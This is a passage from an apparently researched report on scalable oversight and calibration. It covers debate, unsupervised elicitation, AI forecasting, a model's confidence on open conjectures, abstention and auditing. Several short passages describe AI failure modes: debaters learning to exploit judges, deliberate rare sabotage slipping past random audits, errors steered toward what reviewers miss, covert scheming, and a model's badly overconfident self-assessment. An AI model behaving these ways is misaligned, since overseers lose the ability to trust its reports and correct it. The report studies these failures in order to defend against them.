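An overseer can also train a model only on questions that people can label reliably and hope it does well on harder ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on school science, university science and mathematics, trivia and word problems. The questions were sorted by difficulty, using measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. The paper's score resembles the one above, with the floor set by the performance of a model that has seen no examples and the ceiling by that of a model trained on hard questions.

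Training on easy questions usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. One method used only about ten solved examples in the prompt as training. Easy training data could beat hard data when the hard labels were less reliable, for instance when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On university-level questions, training on eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, while training on third-grade examples recovered 57%.

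These percentages are shares of the gap recovered, not accuracies. Suppose a model gets 30% of hard questions right with no examples, 40% after training on hard questions and 39% after training on easy ones. Training on easy questions has recovered 90% of the gap, but the model is still wrong on 61% of hard questions. If its confidence stayed at a level that suited the easy questions, it would badly mislead an overseer despite the 90% recovery. Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell on harder questions by every measure of difficulty they used, but their main results don't include calibration, so they don't show whether confidence fell too.

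### Consistency in place of labels

Later work removes the labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a model that has only learned to predict text and have it label a set of claims as true or false. Their algorithm begins with a few random labels, then adds or changes one label at a time, usually keeping a change only if it improves a score. The score rises when the model can predict each label from all the others, and falls when labels contradict each other, as when two different answers to one sum are both labeled true. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

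This gave 77% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 78% after training on true labels. The figures on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, were 91% and 92%. For judging which of two chatbot replies was better, the generated labels gave 68%, slightly more than the 65.5% from paid annotators' labels. Accuracy was the main measure, so the calibration of the trained models' probabilities can't be judged from these results.

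Consistency alone can't identify the truth. When the model compares pairs of replies, the only rule is that A can't be better than B while B is better than A. Reversing every label breaks no rule, so the choice between the two versions depends on which concept is easiest for the model to predict. Wen and colleagues confirmed this with a deliberately odd preference for poems that mention the sun, which the model had no reason to predict. Its labels were no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes consistency-based methods as a search for the behaviour to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability, so they depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

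One worry is that the easiest concept is close to truth but distinct from it, such as what people believe. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets designed to include such alternatives. They tested linear probes, a method related to Wen and colleagues' that needs less compute, and probes trained on easy labelled statements. In one test, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. In another, the methods judged whether statements by politicians and other public statements were factually correct. Nearly all produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

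Canavan and colleagues also tested confidence by mixing solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no factual answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the mathematics, where 50% would mean a method was about equally confident on both. Every method without labels for these tasks scored below 60%, including some that separated right from wrong solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. So a method can distinguish right answers from wrong ones and still be almost as confident on questions that have no answer. This failure could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use the method on tasks for which they had no labels.

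Long tasks pose a different problem for consistency training. A short claim can be compared with obvious related claims, such as its negation. AISI's research agenda, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, notes that in general the model has to discover which other questions bear on an answer. It is also unknown whether consistency on any fixed number of these questions is enough to make the whole set consistent. With a fifty-page argument, nobody may think to make the one comparison that would expose the mistake.

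### Debate before a weaker judge

The first debate experiments to help judges on a realistic task used people in every role. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mainly members of a university debating team. Two debaters read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story but saw the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

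The judges stated probabilities and received a score of log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability given to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. Before the deduction for length, 80% on the right answer scores −0.32 and 20% scores −2.32, so the rule heavily penalizes confidence in a wrong answer. With this incentive, and with the correct answer revealed after every debate, the judges were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident when their confidence was high. In a third of their mistakes, they had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before the debaters could reply to their reasoning.

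When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate was no better than consultancy. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) survey earlier work and explain that results with newer models have depended on what the judge can see. Khan and colleagues (2024) hid the source text from the judge and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker models judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) added tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge sees the whole problem, and found smaller gains. Part of the benefit in Khan's setting may come from debaters quoting text the judge cannot see. An overseer with a fifty-page argument usually has the full text and needs help judging it, which is closer to Kenton's added tasks.

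Elasky and colleagues studied that setting by having one model propose a solution and letting a critic agree or disagree. They used programming problems and abstract visual puzzles. The judge was weaker than the debaters in all five pairings. In one pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, while the debater solved 62.5%. Debate improved the judges' verdicts in three pairings, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

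Criticism helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairings where it didn't help, judges often summarised the criticism instead of checking it. A single critique helped about as much as a full debate. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before deployment, but measuring whether the critic beats the judge requires known answers. They scored verdicts of correct or incorrect, so their results don't show whether a judge's probabilities would have been calibrated.

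The best recent evidence on judges' confidence comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 507 human judges chose between a true and a false claim about unfamiliar scientific or technological developments, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after a debate or consultancy. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

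Across two of the debate conditions, 61% of judgements were right. Of the 28% of judgements with a confidence of at least 85, 75% were right, compared with about 56% of the rest. More confident judgements were therefore more accurate, but if the ratings are read as probabilities, the most confident group was overconfident by at least ten points. Some judges may not have meant their ratings as probabilities, because the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". When groups of judges voted, weighting the votes by confidence gave an accuracy of 65%, slightly above the 62.5% from plain voting.

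Language models gained less as judges from the same kind of debate. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. When several copies of one model discussed their verdicts and had to agree, panels that had started with a correct majority fell from 93% to 82%. More diverse panels benefited from discussion, at least with seven judges.

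Training debaters against a judge gives them more opportunity to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which such training raised accuracy on mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They also cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that debate training reduced this kind of exploitation compared with ordinary AI feedback.

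### How far hidden answers can stand in for missing ones

Hase and colleagues conclude that scalable oversight "may be easier than previously thought". They argue that a pretrained model already represents whether a statement is true, and that a few easy examples are enough to bring this out. If the representation doesn't depend on difficulty, it should keep working on statements people can't check. The most striking support comes from a probe that Canavan and colleagues trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. In a 70-billion-parameter model, it distinguished safe computer commands from malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87, but the same approach reached only 0.67 in an 8-billion-parameter model.

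These experiments are evidence that what a model learns from easy tasks can carry over to harder ones, but in all of them someone knew the hidden answers or could find them. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. First, the pretraining data contain plenty of human discussion of the test topics, so the student may only have had to recall what people already knew. Knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to bring out. Second, future models will be very good at predicting people, whereas the students had never learned to predict the small models that supervised them. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but this trend might reverse when the supervisor is human, because the student could learn to predict the supervisor's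 answers.

Critics may also find familiar mistakes easier to demonstrate. One input that produces the wrong output shows that a program is incorrect, and one quotation can settle a question about a story. People are practised at finding such errors because other people make them. If an argument rests on a concept no human has, the critic might be unable to point to a flaw in any way the judge could recognise. None of the experiments here tests this conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that critics will succeed as often on such arguments.

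The weight this evidence deserves depends largely on whether performance declines gradually as tasks get harder. In Hase and colleagues' study, it fell from 74% to 57% without a sudden collapse. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied debate and three other oversight games, and Elasky and colleagues report that success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger. Researchers could extend such trends slightly beyond the last task with an answer key, but Burns and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can extend them reliably across many orders of magnitude.

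The optimistic argument is also mainly about accuracy. An overseer who accepts confident answers and reviews the others needs confidence to be well calibrated at the top of the scale. Bowman and colleagues' voters and the human judges in both debate studies were overconfident there. Better oversight methods might raise accuracy further without correcting this overconfidence.

One of Wen and colleagues' experiments partly avoids the objection that experts could have supplied the answers. The task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, and the correct answers came from what the bloggers had stated about themselves. Five annotators were right only 60% of the time, while a model trained on its own consistent labels reached 80%, about the same as with true labels. Researchers could measure calibration on many tasks like this, where people judge poorly but the answer is on record,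 and check whether a model's confidence follows the record or the annotators' opinions.

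## Records of answers whose truth became known later

The experiments so far all used questions whose answers somebody already knew. When an AI system forecasts an election or tries to settle an open conjecture, nobody knows the answer yet. The answer becomes known later without an experimenter arranging it, and anyone who recorded the system's probabilities can then check them against it. The model also can't have memorised the answer, because nobody had written it down.

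Forecasts and proofs test confidence in somewhat different ways. A forecaster who gives an event 60% may know as much about it as anyone could, because the event depends on things that have not happened yet. A proof is already valid or invalid, so a model that gives it 60% is uncertain only about its own reasoning. The mathematical records are closer to the situation of an overseer assessing a fifty-page argument, but the forecasting records are much larger.

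### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") and ten professional forecasters give probabilities for the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026, when the two teams had 99 questions in common.

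On a yes-or-no question, the score is

$$100\times\ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}$$

A score of −20.03 means that if the professionals gave the eventual outcome a 60% chance, the bots gave it about 49%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 59.8%. These are averages, and the bots can be far ahead or far behind on any single question. Four of the ten professionals also outscored every individual bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

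Other comparisons from 2026 also put the best AI systems roughly level with the best people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those agents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, and it admits that its own experience with clients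 is a small sample.

### Scores and calibration come apart

A head-to-head score can't show whether either team is calibrated. If the bots and the professionals both gave 90% to events that happen 70% of the time, they would tie.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) measured both qualities on events traded in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. The language models had Brier scores between 0.18 and 0.22. The Brier score is the average squared difference between probability and outcome, so lower is better. The leading models had about the same Brier score as the market, but every model tested had a lower calibration error than the market. The models also ranked differently on the two measures.

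According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), a 2025 study by Nel found, by contrast, that leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the market Kalshi, and that most would have scored better if they had forecast the average outcome every time. The results may differ because of the choice of questions or the information the models received. Both studies predate the systems that matched the professionals, so neither shows how well calibrated those systems are.

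Li and colleagues tested six older models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, without giving them access to news. On events after the models' training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, only slightly better than the 0.216 for a constant forecast. The subject made more difference than the version of Claude. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sport. On the same 34 questions about geopolitics, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, so an overseer could not have assumed that the subjects one model forecast best would also be its successor's best. But with only 34 questions, a few surprising events could account for much of that gap.

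These differences between subjects are not differences in calibration. If half of the questions in a subject resolve "yes", a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. If a tenth do, a constant forecast of 10% is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09. Comparing calibration across subjects requires splitting each subject's Brier score into its parts, as in the first section.

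Crowd forecasts show why splitting results by subject matters. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An overseer who looked only at the overall match would have missed these biases. Multicalibration is meant to catch such errors, and a million outcomes provide plenty of data to correct them.

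### Questions that resolve late or never

People who write forecasting questions choose ones that will have a clear answer, usually soon. The questions in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament all resolved within about five months. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but it fairly objects that short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. *LEAP* (2026), which tests a method for combining pieces of evidence into a forecast, finds that forecasting gets harder the further away the outcome is. Good calibration over three months is therefore weak evidence about forecasts for 2035.

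Scoring forecasts as they resolve creates a bias, because only a "yes" can resolve before the deadline. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a model gives a 50% probability to each of 100 events happening by the end of 2030. The model is perfectly calibrated, and 50 of the events happen, ten in each year. At the end of 2026, ten questions have resolved, all "yes", so the model looks underconfident by 50 percentage points. Selective checking of claims causes the same kind of error. The remedy here is to choose which questions to score by their deadline, not by whether they have resolved.

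Some questions never resolve. A government that wants to know whether a policy would cause a recession can see what happens with the policy or without it, but not both. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses how far forecasting skill extends to such questions. The closest questions that people can check are conditional ones, such as how likely a stock-market crash is if a particular party wins an election. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. This is one of the few direct tests of transfer in forecasting, and the result was negative, although it concerned overall forecast quality, not calibration alone, and the systems have since improved. The experts Alexander consulted expect conditional forecasting to improve gradually.

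The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, for questions of cause and effect. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what the decision caused. They still have to assume that skill drops about as much from ordinary to causal questions in the game as it does in the real world.

Forecasts of AI progress are another weak spot. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it solved one. A single surprise proves little, since one in 20 events given a 5% chance should happen. Alexander's case rests on a longer run of forecasts that underestimated the speed of progress every year, though some experts deny there is anything to explain. If the pattern is real, an overseer who uses AI forecasts to plan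 for more capable AI would be relying on them for the questions where they have been least reliable.

### Confidence stated before attempting open conjectures

A record from mathematics is closer to the overseer's problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes with differential equations. The model had to choose conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling and give a probability for each. It did this on August 12, 2026, then worked on all 100 until September 1.

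The researchers removed 13 conjectures from the main analysis. Eight were already solved when the model gave its probabilities, although its list described five of these as open. Three had no clear true-or-false statement. The model answered the other two correctly as worded, but only because the wording left out a condition. For the remaining 87, the model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54, but it solved nine.

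| Stated confidence | Conjectures | Average confidence | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The calibration error was 51 points. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time and far worse than the 0.093 for always forecasting the true success rate. The model's confidence was still of some use for choosing problems, since it was higher for a solved conjecture than for an unsolved one about 71% of the time (an AUROC of 0.71). But with only nine successes, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.1, so the evidence for a useful ranking is much weaker than the evidence for overconfidence.

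The way the model chose the conjectures can't by itself explain the overconfidence. If its probabilities had been calibrated over all the conjectures it considered, they would also have been calibrated over those it rated at 50% or higher. The request for 100 conjectures may have led it to raise some probabilities to that threshold, but that wouldn't explain why 14 of the 17 conjectures in the 70–79% band failed. Khaitan and colleagues attribute much of the error to the model mistaking a promising reduction for a complete proof. For example, it gave one problem 90% and then reduced it to a set of inequalities it could not prove.

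This is strong evidence that a model's predictions of its own success on research problems can be badly miscalibrated. It is weaker evidence about whether calibration transfers from checkable tasks, because Khaitan and colleagues tested the model only on open conjectures. The model may have been well calibrated on mathematics with known answers, or it may have been miscalibrated there too.

The study also measured the model's confidence that it would find a proof, which can differ greatly from its confidence that a finished proof is correct. The overseer in the opening example needs the second kind. The model offered solutions to 11 conjectures that were open when it gave its probabilities. All 11 were correct for the conjectures as worded, and nine settled the intended question. But a separate copy of the model had reviewed each solution before the researchers accepted it, and all 11 now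 have Lean proofs, so their accuracy is little evidence about proofs that nobody has checked.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts was a much larger set of answers to open problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. In *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, Chen (2026) reports OpenAI's general warning that some results without formal proofs may contain errors, but describes no probability for any individual paper. Without stated confidence, the release can provide evidence only about the model's accuracy, not its calibration.

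Even for accuracy, the first day's evidence gives only a minimum error rate. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew were less than 1% of the roughly 400 without Lean code, but a flawed paper that no expert had yet read would still have counted as sound. The three withdrawals are also not three independent failures, since Retraction Watch traces them all to one sign error. A better estimate would require picking papers without Lean code at random and refereeing each one fully. If 60 papers chosen this way contained no errors, the error rate among the rest would probably be below 5%.

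A formal proof can also rest on assumptions whose truth people still have to judge. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics for Lean, lacks several theories that geometric analysts use every day. Where a conjecture depended on one of these, Khaitan and colleagues wrote the missing facts into the Lean file as assumptions. Lean then confirmed only that the conclusion followed from them. Counterexamples were easier because the model could write the object down explicitly and prove that it had every property required.

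Khaitan and colleagues checked that each Lean statement matched the original conjecture by having one model translate it back into English and another compare the translation with the source. In one early draft, this exposed a missing change of scale that would have left the theorem with a condition with no real content. All 13 files eventually passed this comparison, but the second model can be wrong.

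### What to record in advance

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is an example of a useful public record. It lists probabilities from experts, a forecasting community and three AI forecasting companies, along with the AI systems' reasons. Each comparison is dated, and readers can sort the questions by how far away the outcome is and whether it is known yet.

To test transfer, a laboratory would have to go further and calibrate the model on checkable tasks, then freeze both the model and the correction, because the test is whether that correction still works on the harder tasks. It would draw those tasks at random before anyone knew which ones would be settled, and keep the unsettled ones in the count. For each task it would record the exact statement, the features that define its groups, and the time and computing power allowed. Khaitan and colleagues set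 no fixed budget, so some of their failures might have become successes with another month's work.

The laboratory would record the model's probability of being correct before it attempts a task, and again for its finished answer. It should also ask the overseers, before the truth is known, which answers they believe and how strongly. It can then check later whether the model's confidence tracked the truth or the overseers' approval.

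Such a record would need many settled answers. Measuring accuracy near 80% with a standard error of five points takes 64 independent answers, and the 80–89% band in the conjecture study had eight. Covering five groups of tasks at five confidence levels each would take well over a thousand answers. Answers that share an argument provide less information than independent ones. In the same study, one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

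## Abstaining, auditing and combining claims

An overseer can seldom wait for a thousand hard questions to be resolved before deciding which of the model's answers to use. The overseer can refuse to use the model on unfamiliar tasks, check a few answers thoroughly, or weigh the model's confidence against a person's. Most important decisions depend on many answers, so someone also has to combine them. All of these practices rest on assumptions, though they assume less than simply trusting the model's confidence does.

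### Refusing single tasks

The impossibility results for unfamiliar targets apply to algorithms that have to answer every task. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which treats abstention as handing over to an expert, explains that algorithms can avoid these results if they are allowed to refuse tasks. The central result, from Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), is a guarantee that holds for any source and any target, even if the two don't overlap.

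The Rejectron algorithm needs labelled tasks from the source, unlabelled tasks from the target and a class of rules. For an overseer, each rule would predict from a task's features whether the model's answer is right.

1. Choose a rule h that fits all the checked tasks.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on every checked task but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the unchecked tasks, not counting those already refused.
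3. Refuse every task on which the two rules disagree, then return to step 2. Stop when no such rule is left.

Suppose every rule has the form "right up to a certain length and wrong beyond it", and the overseer has checked only arguments of up to 20 pages, all of them right. Both "right at any length" and "right up to 20 pages" fit these results, so the algorithm abstains on longer arguments. If the overseer then checks a 40-page argument and finds it wrong, only arguments between 20 and 40 pages remain in doubt.

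The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the class. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the unchecked tasks it still accepts, the true rule would qualify in step 2, so the algorithm could not have stopped.

This reasoning even applies to the two reporters described by Christiano and colleagues, which agree wherever people can see what happened. If the class contained both reporters, and they disagreed often enough, the algorithm would abstain on cases of hidden tampering. But a class broad enough to contain both would probably contain many other rules that fit the checked tasks, and their disagreements could make the algorithm abstain on nearly every unfamiliar case.

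With n labelled and n unlabelled tasks, a class of VC dimension d and an accepted chance of failure δ, Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee that the algorithm errs on at most 2ε\* of the target and refuses at most ε\* of new tasks from the source, where

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 tasks of each kind, the limits are 20% for errors and 10% for refusals. With a million tasks of each kind, they fall to about 7% and 3.4%. For some classes, no algorithm can do much better.

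The limit on refusals applies to tasks like the checked ones. On the target, the refusal rate can be higher by up to the total variation distance, the share of the target that would have to change to match the source. If half of the target is research arguments of a kind nobody has checked, the algorithm may refuse all of them. The error rate is a share of all target tasks, including those the algorithm refuses. If it refuses 90% of the target and errs on 5% of it, half of the answers it accepts are wrong.

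Goldwasser and colleagues rule out concept shift by assuming that the same true rule applies to both source and target tasks. They also mostly assume that the features determine whether an answer is right, which is rarely true of a language model's answers. If the best rule in the class errs on up to 2% of tasks in both source and target, no algorithm can guarantee both an error rate below 5% on the target and a refusal rate below 5% on the source.

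Their experiments used images of handwritten letters. In one, an adversary found images that a classifier misclassified and filled half of the target with near-identical copies of them. SelectiveNet, an established method that decides what to refuse without using the target data, accepted the copies and misclassified them. A simple version of the new method trained a second classifier to distinguish target images from source images, then refused images that clearly came from the target. It achieved low error on the target while refusing few ordinary letters. This is encouraging for an overseer whose model redrafts its answers until the confidence is high. Redrafting also fills the target with the model's own persuasive mistakes, and the overseer may be able to spot an unusual cluster of similar answers before anyone knows which are wrong.

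### Refusing a whole batch

A coarser approach is to test a whole batch of tasks and decide whether to use the model on it at all. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) require that the model's predictions have a low error rate on any batch the test accepts, and that the test accept with high probability when the batch's inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs.

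One of their tests compares moments, which are averages of features and of products of features. Suppose half of the checked tasks are long, half come from an unfamiliar field, and a quarter are both. In the target, half are both and the rest are neither. The average of each feature matches, but the average of their product is 0.25 for the checked tasks and 0.5 for the target, so the test rejects the batch. If all the moments up to a chosen degree match, the algorithm fits a polynomial of that degree to the checked tasks and uses it for the target. The method is efficient for small decision trees and some other simple classes when the checked tasks' inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. For convex sets, however, Klivans and colleagues prove that any test of this kind takes time exponential in the number of features, even though learning without a shift is much faster.

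The test must accept when the inputs match, but otherwise it may reject a batch on which the model would have done well. Acceptance also doesn't rule out concept shift. The guaranteed error includes a multiple of λ, the term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound that can't be estimated without target labels, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no test can avoid a term of this size.

Klivans and colleagues also show that any algorithm that meets the guarantee for refusing single tasks can be used to test whole batches. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) treats the ability to refuse single tasks and the ability to test batches as equivalent. An overseer who finds a reliable way to recognise bad batches may therefore be close to finding a way to recognise individual bad tasks.

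### Margins that grow with unfamiliarity

An overseer may want to predict a number, such as the hours an expert will need to repair a proof. Conformal prediction puts a margin around the prediction so that the interval contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The overseer measures the size of the predictor's error on each of 99 checked cases and uses the 90th smallest as the margin. If a new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the margin 90% of the time. This holds however inaccurate the predictor is, though an inaccurate one needs a wide margin.

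The ranking argument fails when the new case comes from a different distribution. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repaired it by giving each checked case a share of the ranking in proportion to its weight w, the density ratio from the transfer theorem. The new case, whose miss is unknown, counts as an infinite miss with the share

$$\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)}$$

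When this share exceeds 10%, no finite margin can guarantee 90% coverage, so the interval becomes infinite. With 99 checked cases of weight 1, this happens to any new case with a weight above 11. An infinite interval is in effect an abstention, and it occurs where the overseer has checked too few similar cases.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, using 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary intervals with a 90% target contained 90.2% of outcomes without a shift but only 82.2% after an artificial shift. The correct weights raised this to 90.8%, and weights estimated from unlabelled inputs gave 91.0%.

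Weighting also reduces the effective number of checked cases, commonly calculated as (Σw)²/Σw². If 80 of 100 checked tasks are short, with a weight of 0.25, and 20 are long, with a weight of 4, the effective number is 100²/325, or about 31. In the aerofoil experiment, coverage varied more between splits after weighting, and the smaller effective sample fully explained this. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) used the same data and kept coverage closer to 90% with intervals of about the same width.

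The method assumes covariate shift, overlap and accurate weights. Its 90% coverage is an average over the target distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that guaranteeing 90% coverage for every input, whatever the distribution, would require intervals of infinite average length.

### A certificate from 200 questions

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked how much autonomy 200 labelled questions can justify. The study tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests, school science and TruthfulQA, for a total of 22 model-test pairs. Each model stated a confidence with its answer. Answers with confidence above a threshold would go out without review, and a person would handle the rest.

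To choose the threshold, Shen counted the errors above each candidate value among the 200 questions and calculated the Clopper–Pearson upper limit. This is the highest error rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so Shen divided the 5% by the number of candidates. Shen then certified the lowest threshold whose limit was within the risk budget.

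With a budget of 20% errors, three of the 22 pairs received a certificate.

| Model | Test | Answered without review | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | School science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | School science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The sample was too small to certify any model at an error budget of 10%, although the best model's actual error rate was 8.1%. Even with a single threshold, certifying a 10% limit from 200 answers allows at most 12 errors, and a model that errs 8.1% of the time would make about 16.

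Better calibration would not have helped much. Shen proves that any adjustment that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence leaves the overseer with the same choices between coverage and risk, and changes only the threshold for each choice. The larger models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs of at most 0.66, so raising the threshold removed few errors.

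The certificate assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the 200. When Shen applied thresholds chosen for a 20% budget on school science to a different test, TruthfulQA, five models exceeded the budget by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Adjusting the confidence separately for each test reduced one model's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9 but left another's near 30. These small models are well behind the current best. A stronger model would pass more often but would still need a new certificate, and therefore new labels, for each new kind of task.

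AISI points out that letting a model refuse difficult cases also creates a problem in training, because developers lose its responses to the inputs they most need to learn from. It lists as an open problem whether an oversight method, such as a "selective debate", could abstain on unsafe questions and still limit how far the overall results fall short of the best available policy.

### Auditing at random

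When a check exists but takes too many resources to run on every hard task, the overseer can run it on a random sample. The audited tasks then come from the target distribution, which restores overlap and makes the transfer theorem unnecessary.

If a fraction p of the answers are wrong, the chance that n random audits find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. An overseer who audits 300 answers and finds no error can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 audits without an error.

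The same calculation can test the model's confidence. The overseer would audit 300 of the answers marked 99% or higher. Finding no errors would support the model's figure for those tasks, regardless of their features or how unfamiliar they are. To cover 20 groups of tasks, the overseer would need 300 audits in each, and the upper limit on the error rate that holds for every group simultaneously would rise to about 2%.

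If checking one fifty-page argument takes an expert two weeks, auditing 300 takes about 12 years of expert time. That may be reasonable for a company that will rely on hundreds of thousands of such arguments, but not for one that will rely on only forty.

The overseer has to draw the sample after the model has finished its answers, and the model must not be able to tell which tasks people will audit. Even so, a random audit is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model deliberately sabotages one task in 10,000, a random audit of 300 tasks has a 3% chance of including a sabotaged one.

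An audit also measures only the errors the auditor can see. If experts catch 80% of errors, 300 checks that find no errors put the upper limit on the error rate at 1.25%, which is tolerable. But the catch rate may be far lower for some errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to notice. More audits by the same reviewers wouldn't correct this.

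Some claims can't be checked, no matter how much effort goes into it. Bowkis and colleagues' main example is the claim that a new AI system is not scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Developers can't safely put a dangerous system in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or probes of its internal activity, and judge how well those reflect the system's behaviour. An audit of that judgement would be another judgement of the same kind. If the argument for the claim uses concepts that no person understands, an audit would measure only how often auditors object to it.

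Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on research projects completed after the model's training data ended, where the results are known but the model can't have seen them. This provides real outcomes for difficult judgements, but it also brings back the transfer problem, because the overseer has to assume that the model's judgement is as good on the open question as on the completed projects.

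### Ratings that people did not give at random

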